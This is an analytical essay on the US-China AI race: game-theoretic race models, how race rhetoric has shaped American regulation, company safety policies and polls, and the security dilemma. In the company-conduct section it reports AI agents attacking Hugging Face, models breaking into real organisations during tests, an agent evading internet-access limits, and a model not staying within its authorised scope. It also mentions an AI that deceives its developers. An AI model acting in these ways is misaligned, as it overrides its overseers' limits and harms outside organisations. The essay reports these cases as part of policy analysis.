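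More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. In one simulation with e at 0.9, states that know each other's capabilities are safer than states that know only their own when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Where luck matters a lot, a state that learns it is far behind can stop taking risks, and one that learns it is level with its rivals gains little by cutting safety.

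Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range was much narrower. The American government then spent heavily and pressed on despite concern that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. That fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain the hurry by itself.

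Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the missile race of the 1950s as an example. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had really been far ahead and had proved it. This is hard to believe of a superpower in the Cold War. The example is better evidence that overestimating a rival can start a build-up.

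It is unclear how decisive AI development is. Developers can predict fairly well that more compute will improve a model, which suggests a high m. But a new idea can let a laboratory with fewer chips catch up on some tasks, as DeepSeek did with R1, which suggests a lower m. The race model therefore doesn't show whether publishing the gap between American and Chinese AI models makes the competition safer.

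### Safety research that backfires

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose how safe to be. Safety can also improve because researchers learn how to make a technology less dangerous. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that this kind of improvement can increase the total risk.

In one model, two states learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version makes the state more likely to win the race, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

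In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back at first and use only the weaker version if the follower catches up. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. Research that reduced the risk of each deployment from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states would deploy dangerous systems they had been avoiding.

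This is called risk compensation, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. In the model, it stops being a problem once the technology is safe enough that both states are deploying it anyway, because any further improvement then reduces the risk. More hostile states reach that point sooner, so safety research is least likely to backfire between bitter rivals. If American and Chinese laboratories would release their most powerful models regardless, risk compensation is a weak argument against sharing safety research with China. It is a better argument against announcing a partial fix for something that both governments have so far considered too dangerous to use, such as a fully autonomous weapon.

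*Safety Not Guaranteed* also challenges the idea that a bigger lead makes a race safer. In its model, the follower can deploy a dangerous system of its own, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it can only threaten to overtake. If the two states are very hostile and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, it may take more safety risks while it is behind and become more careful once it has caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare the follower to a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race. That runner is more tempted to cheat than one who is hopelessly behind and gives up, or one who is level and might win honestly.

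Chip controls could therefore increase or reduce the danger, depending on how far behind they leave China. A country too far behind to compete has little reason to gamble, but one that is half a year behind and expects the gap to grow might have a strong reason. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the result to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap. They say that reducing enmity may work better, and in their model enmity never makes a race safer.

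*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies one way for a follower to get out of this position, which is to agree not to pursue a particular technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader.

### When regulation helps

Companies may also choose strategies by copying whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory. Imaginary developers race in pairs, and successful strategies spread. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start carefully and then copy their rival's last move.

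Let v be how many times faster a developer works if it ignores safety, and let p be the chance that a developer who always ignores it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. When the prize is large and close, developers as a group do better by cutting corners if the extra speed outweighs the losses:

v × (1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/v

But cutting corners also spreads at higher levels of risk, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Han and colleagues find that safety becomes the usual behaviour only when

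p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If ignoring safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, there are three possible situations:

| Chance of a setback | Best for developers as a group | What developers end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cutting corners | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Cutting corners | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | None |

The middle range gets bigger with more developers in the race, because at least one of them is more likely to cut corners and win. If the prize is a long way off, developers may instead be more careful than is good for them, and in that case Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk.

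The claim that regulation can do harm depends on Han and colleagues measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. They also consider setbacks that hurt a developer's rivals and find the same three situations, but they don't count harm to anyone outside the race. A 30 per cent chance of disaster might be acceptable to companies hoping for an enormous prize, but much less so to everyone else who had to live with the result. If the model included the public, regulation would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

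### Firms that pace themselves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that, like real developers, can slow down, watch what their rival does and speed up again. Each firm chooses how fast to advance at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

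The firms race if the risk is low and pace themselves if it is high. Pacing mostly means that the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely.

The payoffs in the model show how much risk a firm that cares only about profit will accept. Two firms that start level, with capabilities exactly as advanced as safety research, do better by pacing when

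annual risk of disaster from racing ≥ (1 − g) × annual growth in profits from racing

If racing would make profits grow by 20 per cent a year, and safety research can move at half the firms' top speed, pacing is worthwhile for the firms only when racing carries at least about a 10 per cent risk of disaster a year. The threshold is this high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they gave any weight to the harm a disaster does to others.

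In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher chance of catastrophe, rather than a larger catastrophe, makes restraint more attractive. The result still contrasts with *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the players race however bad the catastrophe would be. The results differ because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader who stops makes everyone safer.

In their model, secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds if it can hide new capabilities until release. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners in a race with a single decision, but when rivals can keep adjusting, the same knowledge lets each check that the other is holding back. A government that wants an agreement therefore has more use for openness than one that expects no agreement.

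### A race game with human players

All these models assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved them forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

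Each Unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk, for someone who always chose Unsafe, was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players facing a higher maximum would be more careful, and that players' general attitudes to risk would help explain their choices.

The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often at 90 per cent as at 60, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if their opponent had just chosen it.

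The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was only just statistically significant in one of the two main versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being behind was, if anything, in the opposite direction. The researchers also had not planned this analysis in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely.

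The game provides some support for the claim in *Racing to the Precipice* that each team cuts its precautions because the others do. But setbacks in the game affected only the player who took the risk, so it cannot show how people behave when a mistake would harm everyone. The players were also not heads of government with advisers and months to decide.

### Whether safety costs speed

Most of these models assume that safety work slows a developer down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the delay an "alignment tax". Some precautions do delay a release, as when a company spends three months testing a finished AI system. But other safety work improves the product, because customers prefer a system that follows instructions and does not delete their files.

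This can change the results a lot. Suppose the first half of safety, up to s = 0.5, does not slow a team down. A follower then gains nothing by cutting it. In the worst case in the first table, with a lead of 0.25 and enmity of 1, the leader could keep that 0.5 and use its lead to add another 0.25. Its safety would be 0.75 instead of 0.25, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 25 per cent.

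The race would still discourage the precautions that do take time, and these may be the ones that matter most for very advanced systems. For example, an AI that deceived its developers could still please its customers for years. Racing can also reduce safety in ways the models mostly leave out. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make the United States and China less able to cooperate on essential safety research, and to encourage secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks.

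### Whether one winner takes everything

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race ends when one team builds its AI. The competition between the United States and China has no obvious finish line, and so far the follower has usually caught up within months. If second place is nearly as good as first, e (how bad it is to lose) should be low, and the leader risks little by being careful. The model is then a reason for concern mainly if a short lead could become decisive, or if governments wrongly believe it could. A mistaken belief would be enough, because teams choose their level of safety according to how bad they think losing would be.

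Having no single winner can also reduce investment in safety. In the original model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careful winner protects everyone. In reality, a second laboratory might release a dangerous system a few months after the first releases a safe one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome as well, both states invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

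### Who the players are

Most models of races between countries treat each country as a single player, although the leading American companies are also racing each other. Counting the companies separately makes the race look more dangerous. With e and μ both at 1 and every team's capability known to all, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 per cent for five. Rendall and colleagues also warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines what happens to everyone.

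The leader's safety depends on its gap to the team just behind it. That team is probably another American company at present, and chip controls on China do not widen the gap between the two.

American companies presumably fear each other's success less than Washington fears China's. If enmity differs between rivals, the leader has to keep its safety below Δ/e for each one. An American rival that is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.2 limits the leader's safety to 0.25, and so does a Chinese rival that is 0.25 behind with an enmity of 1. Here, holding China back further would not make the leader any safer unless the American companies also stopped racing each other.

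A government could help them do so by imposing the same safety rules on every company in its territory, but it would be less willing to if it was worried about a foreign rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, much as they tend to take more care to avoid military casualties. But in their model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's lower investment in safety.

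## How the race framing has affected safety rules, company conduct and public opinion

Talk of a race could make AI less safe even if nobody is racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned of this in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, nearly five years before ChatGPT appeared. They thought an actual race might lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and might make conflict more likely. But they treated the rhetoric as a separate risk, because it can make careful public debate seem unnecessary and can persuade a rival to start racing.

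The US government has since made the race framing official policy, most visibly in its 2025 AI action plan, so the prediction can now be compared with what happened. The framing's effect is hard to isolate, because companies disliked regulation and many Americans distrusted China before they had heard of an AI race. A politician who cites China when opposing a rule might have opposed it anyway.

### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

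The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the most detailed case that the race framing has damaged regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has an unassailable lead, or "win first, tidy up later". Without settling whether the race is real, he argues that even in a real race, putting off rules would be worthwhile only if extra speed produced a lasting lead, rules slowed developers enough to matter, and being first added more to national security than lightly governed AI took away.

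As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri cites the fall in the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on the Arena website, from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Percentages of Arena points mean very little, though measurements in months also show Chinese developers catching up with any given American model fairly soon. But Abiri doesn't really distinguish a lead that runs out from one that American companies keep renewing, which is worth more.

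He has better grounds for doubting that rules slow AI development much, though the effect depends on the rule. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, which on the whole has had small effects on competitiveness. Publishing a safety plan takes a company little time. A compulsory three-month test before each release would take longer, and would cut the present lead over China by about half if Chinese companies did no such testing. Even this delay would not accumulate from one model to the next if developers could work on the next model while they waited.

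Finally, Abiri argues that unregulated AI also endangers the country that builds it. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. The argument works best for biological weapons, since an epidemic that starts with a misused American model can kill Americans. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because the country with the best model can also use it to find and fix its own software flaws before others exploit them. If each government drops its safeguards because the other might, both end up exposed, which Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation.

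### The race argument in American law

American officials have used the race framing to argue against AI regulation. When President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, the White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing that May, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with "European-style regulations".

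The race framing has mainly been used against state AI laws. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, points out that the states, not the federal government, lead on AI regulation in the United States. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked Washington for relief from state rules. OpenAI said these rules could weaken the country's competitiveness and national security, and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer made a similar case in the online journal Lawfare, where they feared that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American innovation just as competition with China was intensifying. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* quotes and disputes their argument.

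In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that the country might lose to China without it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the original provision would have blocked most of these laws without replacing them with federal rules. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* recounts that Republican leaders tried again later that year and failed.

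Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Its opening section describes a race with adversaries for supremacy and states that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and Trump's advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework for Congress.

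The argument came up again in June 2026, when the administration was considering safety tests for AI models before release, modelled on the approval of new medicines. David Sacks, who had left his post as White House adviser on AI, said the United States could lose the race to China with "an FDA for AI", according to the Politico report *People around the world see a winner on AI*. About a month earlier, a senior White House economic adviser had said that officials were considering such a scheme. So people who shared the goal of beating China disagreed about whether that goal ruled out compulsory testing.

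Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation before AI was the issue. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. AI Now Institute's *US China AI Race* describes the use of the same argument against competition and privacy law. This suggests that some of these rules would have met the same opposition without an AI race, and that the race mostly gave opponents a better reason to cite in public.

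The Senate vote seems to contradict Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Senators from both parties heard the China argument and almost all voted the other way, though many were probably thinking of child safety or their own states' powers rather than frontier models.

### The rules that passed anyway

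California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Most of the leading American laboratories are based in California or do business there, so the law reaches nearly all of them. In the same month that Trump issued an order against such laws, New York's governor signed a comparable one, which applies from January 2027.

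Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and applicants. Legislators passed the law in 2024, so it is poor evidence of how states respond to the pressure of 2025, but it does show how much the proposed ban would have covered. The ban's supporters wanted to suspend this law along with the rest, even though a rule about hiring software has almost no bearing on who builds the most capable model.

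The race framing has also produced regulation, such as export controls on chips, which have cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. The November 2026 rule on rented chips makes suppliers find out who is using a data centre on another continent, which is more intrusive than anything in California's law. Some conservatives also use the race to argue for safety rules. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that China will win if nobody uses American technology, and that Americans will be slow to adopt products they don't trust. The framing seems to favour rules that hurt China over rules that slow American companies down, more than it favours deregulation in general.

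China's rules suggest that a country in an AI race can still regulate the technology. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Rules on humanlike AI companions followed in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some of their customised agents to comply. California, by comparison, requires developers to disclose their practices but not to pass an assessment.

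Abiri thinks Beijing also sacrifices some regulation to compete. The 2023 draft of its rules would have required a licence for every service, but the final text dropped this, along with an unrealistic demand that all output be accurate. He cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach may give its firms a short-term advantage. But the government kept control over what the models tell people, which matters most to it. The Chinese case suggests that a government in a race gives up the rules it cares about least, and these could easily include rules against catastrophic accidents.

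### What companies did, and the reasons they gave

The law usually leaves companies to decide how long to test a model and whether to release it, so race talk could do more damage to these decisions than to legislation in Congress. The clearest example of a company citing geopolitical rivalry for a change in policy is Google, which in February 2025 dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons. Two of its executives wrote at the time that there was a "global competition" and that "democracies should lead".

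A year later, Anthropic changed a more central safety promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the models it was building. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), its new policy, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer commits it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning of the leading team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

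The competitor can be an American company. Anthropic would seldom have a significant lead over both OpenAI and Google, so the exception would probably apply most of the time even without Chinese rivals. The policy is good evidence that competition weakens safety promises, but that competition is mostly between American companies.

Within months of Anthropic's change, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work. OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments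 for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

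| Company decision | Reason reported | Rival in that reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons promise, February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI | Foreign rivals, unnamed |
| Anthropic narrows its promise to pause, February 2026 | Pausing without a significant lead | Any competitor |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Agents attacked another company | None |
| Anthropic pauses some training, August 2026 | Models broke into real organisations | None |
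| OpenAI pauses again, September 2026 | An agent evaded internet limits | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | None |

None of the reported reasons for the pauses involved China or a domestic rival, and competition did not prevent the pauses. OpenAI's second pause came within days of Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 5.5, when a company thinking only about the race would have hurried. This contradicts a simple version of the race argument, in which nobody can risk stopping.

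A weaker version of the claim that competition prevents companies from stopping still holds. The companies stopped after their systems had already attacked outsiders, which gave them legal and commercial reasons to act as well as ethical ones. The August pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of the work, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. An accident can outweigh competition for a while, but the pauses don't show whether companies would stop for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, which is what the promise that Anthropic changed was meant to ensure.

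Executives' statements about China have also changed with circumstances. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that pausing American AI development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries, but in September 2026 he publicly called for pacing frontier AI development.

### Support for leading, and for rules

If the race framing reduced voters' support for regulation, that support should be weak among people who care about beating China. Many Americans do care about leading in AI, though the share depends on how the question is worded. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 adults surveyed in spring 2025 rated American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 per cent gave it 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of 3,488 adults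 called it extremely or very important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all.

Many Americans also think their country is behind. Pew found that 36 per cent believed China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent believed the United States was, although nearly every measurement of the models suggests the opposite. Recent talk of a race may explain less of this belief than one would guess, because in a survey published in 2019, 52 per cent of Americans already rated Chinese AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46 per cent said the same of American research.

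Yet in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Among Republicans, more chose regulation than opposed it. A survey by the same firm a year earlier found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's progress. Voters apparently want both regulation and an American lead, but choose safety when they have to pick one.

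Organisations with a position on regulation paid for many of these polls, so the wording deserves scrutiny. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that between 59 and 78 per cent supported federal oversight across eight versions of the question. Only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI. The industry group TechNet's *New Poll* reports that 70 per cent worried about China beating the United States, 67 per cent thought a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to keep up, and 76 per cent preferred a single national policy.

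These results can be consistent. Half of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted states to regulate until Congress passes a federal law. A voter with that view could tell TechNet that one national policy would be better and still oppose banning state laws without replacing them.

The race argument persuades some people. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes message tests in which some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so their concern was that only one side would be bound. Gallup found a larger shift on weapons. Support for developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons rose from 39 per cent to 53 per cent if other countries developed them first. The public may respond much more to a rival in military AI, where the arms race is easier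 to recognise, than in rules for chatbots.

### Experiments that vary the message

Polls like these cannot isolate the effect of a message, because people who worry about China differ from others in many ways. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the best-known one in 2019, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, with a sample of 2,000 American adults.

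All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more. Another read a news article in which a national security official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. A third read a warning that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. The fourth read the same warning with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people. All participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

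Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, which appears to be a relative fall in the average score, not a fall of 27 percentage points. None of the articles changed support for cooperation much, and the nationalist one had little effect on support for military investment either. People also saw less conflict between military investment and cooperation than politicians do, as their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

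The Musk result may be due to chance. With three articles and two questions, there were six chances to find an effect. Even if none of the articles had an effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent). It is also odd that Hawking's version, with the same warning about war, had no comparable effect.

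The design has a bigger limitation for studying race framing. Even the group that read no article had read that an arms race was beginning, so nobody in the experiment answered without the framing. Zhang and Dafoe learned how people respond to different arguments about a race they have been told exists. The data fit two explanations for why the nationalist article failed: the opening sentence may have already influenced everyone, or such messages may not work.

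Newer experiments address the subject indirectly. Cheng (2026) ran a pre-registered experiment, evidently in China, and found that threatening messages about foreign technology significantly lowered people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. This shows that nationalist framing can change attitudes to AI, but not that it makes people want fewer safety rules.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulating AI. So short messages can change opinion on regulation, though these were not about China.

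*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a pilot study of 42 people. Participants put the chance of a robust American-Chinese pause in AI development at 13 per cent without a scenario of AI-driven conflict and at 19 per cent with one. The sample is far too small to rely on, but the unexpected result suggests that fear of a rival could also make people think the two sides will have to reach an agreement.

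### Telling the framing apart from its causes

Only the experiments can show that a message caused anything, and none of them tested whether calling AI a race makes people support fewer safety rules. The legal record shows that officials gave China as a reason, but not whether they would have decided differently without it. The effect of DeepSeek's R1 release is hard to isolate. Americans quickly began talking much more about a race after it, but it came on the day Trump took office, and his party had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order, so any change in Washington that month has at least two possible explanations.

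A better test for voters would be fairly cheap. One group would read about a proposed safety rule, and another would read the same text with a sentence about the race with China. Each group would need about 1,600 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe's groups had about 500 people each, if they divided the sample evenly, so the study could detect only differences of around 9 points or more with the same reliability. Even a convincing result would describe only voters, who mostly favour regulation already. Legislators and their staff matter more, and researchers could vary the arguments in briefings sent to legislative offices and then compare the votes.

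Companies would be the hardest to study and probably the most informative. A researcher would need internal records showing how long each company tested each model and when it learned of its rivals' progress. If testing gets shorter after a strong American release but not after a strong Chinese one, then the race between American companies is lowering safety, regardless of what their executives tell Congress about China.

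## How the race framing affects coordination between the two governments

A government has to guess what a rival government intends, usually from poor evidence. This can lead to a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm the other, and both can end up heavily armed and no safer even if they only want to be safe.

### Jervis's two variables

"Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, uses two variables to explain why some rivals get caught in the security dilemma and others avoid it. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis tests this by asking whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and whether the side that strikes first in a crisis does better. The second variable is whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive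 ones. This is easy with a fortress, which cannot be used to invade, but harder with a tank, which can be used to guard a border or to cross it.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: even peaceful states arm quickly and fear a first strike | Suspicion, but states can protect themselves without threatening others much |
| Observers can tell weapons apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor has good chances | Safest |

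Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter more than which one actually has it. In 1914 many European generals thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, so governments hurried to mobilise. It soon became clear in the trenches that defenders had the advantage.

AI does badly on the second variable because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The same H100 can recommend shoes or pick out vehicles in drone footage, and its owner can switch between them by loading different software. An observer can look at who rents a data centre and which networks it connects to, but these give only clues about how the chips are used. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is meant to separate uses by exempting recommendation systems, which works only if operators are honest about what they run.

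It is hard to judge whether AI favours attackers or defenders, because a model that finds software flaws helps both. An attacker needs only one important flaw that defenders have not repaired, but a defender who gets the better model first can start repairing early. Data centres are expensive, immobile and easy to damage, so some strategists think threats of sabotage could deter a country from seeking dominance.

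Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories "to continue at the frontier" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). If only the leader is safe, the two countries cannot both be safe, so his position would put AI in the most dangerous cell of the table. Bessent also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which is untrue, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

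The race framing makes coordination look harder in two ways. People who say that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest imply that attack has the advantage over defence. If they also treat every new data centre as a move in the contest, they stop trying to distinguish civil from military AI. A government can act on these beliefs even if they are wrong, as European governments did in 1914 when they overestimated the advantage of attacking first.

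### How a defensive step comes to look like a threat

Even if the American chip controls of October 2022 were purely defensive, meant to keep AI chips out of Chinese weapons, licensing officers could not be sure which Chinese buyers would share computing power with the army. Tencent and Alibaba run messaging apps and online shops, but the Pentagon lists them for alleged military ties. The safe course for Washington is therefore to restrict almost every large Chinese buyer.

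Officials in Beijing have to infer the motive for the restrictions. The controls slow down hospitals and carmakers as well as the army. Jake Sullivan's wish for as large a lead as possible and the action plan's reference to "global dominance" sound more like containment, a policy of keeping a rival from growing stronger, than a narrow concern about weapons. Even an official who believed the American explanation would have reason to worry, because a government that can cut off chips for one purpose can later do so for another.

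Beijing funds its own chip industry, steers companies away from Nvidia's H20 and keeps its rare-earth controls in reserve. These are sensible precautions for a country that fears losing its suppliers, but in Washington they can look like preparations to overtake the United States. On that reading, a country that only wanted to trade would presumably buy the better American chips, so China's refusal may mean it is preparing for a confrontation in which American threats no longer work.

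China's own chips also come with no American licence conditions, so its military can use as many as its factories can supply. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. American officials who fear this have a reason to tighten the controls while they still have an effect. Each time they do, self-reliance becomes more urgent for Beijing.

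This account leaves out both countries' other ambitions. China planned to lead the world in AI and subsidised its chipmakers before the controls began. American officials also want more than safety. On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, denied "pursuing the strangulation of China" but said Washington insists on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Chinese leaders could believe his denial and still want to change that balance, because it would put China at a disadvantage.

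If China would try to overtake the United States whatever Washington did, American restraint would achieve little and Beijing might exploit it. The security dilemma better explains why this rivalry keeps intensifying than why it exists.

### The missile gap

The American missile build-up of around 1960 began with an overestimate of Soviet missile strength, the so-called missile gap. In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed gap. In August 1960 American satellites began to return photographs of Soviet territory, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, still above the true number of 4.

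The United States continued its build-up after the agencies corrected their estimate, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far ahead his country was. A year later Nikita Khrushchev was putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think the imbalance was one of his reasons.

American officials today believe that they are ahead in AI, not behind as they feared during the missile gap. Bessent says "obviously the U.S. is ahead", and Trump says it is leading by a lot. The closer parallel is that many people in Washington have assumed Beijing is racing to build superintelligence, although the public evidence for this is thin. If they are wrong, the mistake would be harder to correct than the missile gap, because satellites can photograph missile launchers but can't show what a government intends.

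### Treaties between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements despite their rivalry. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In May 1972 Richard Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam, which Soviet ships used. Less than three weeks later he signed two arms-control agreements in Moscow. One limited missile defences, and the other, SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers.

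SALT I was possible because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the number of warheads kept rising for more than a decade.

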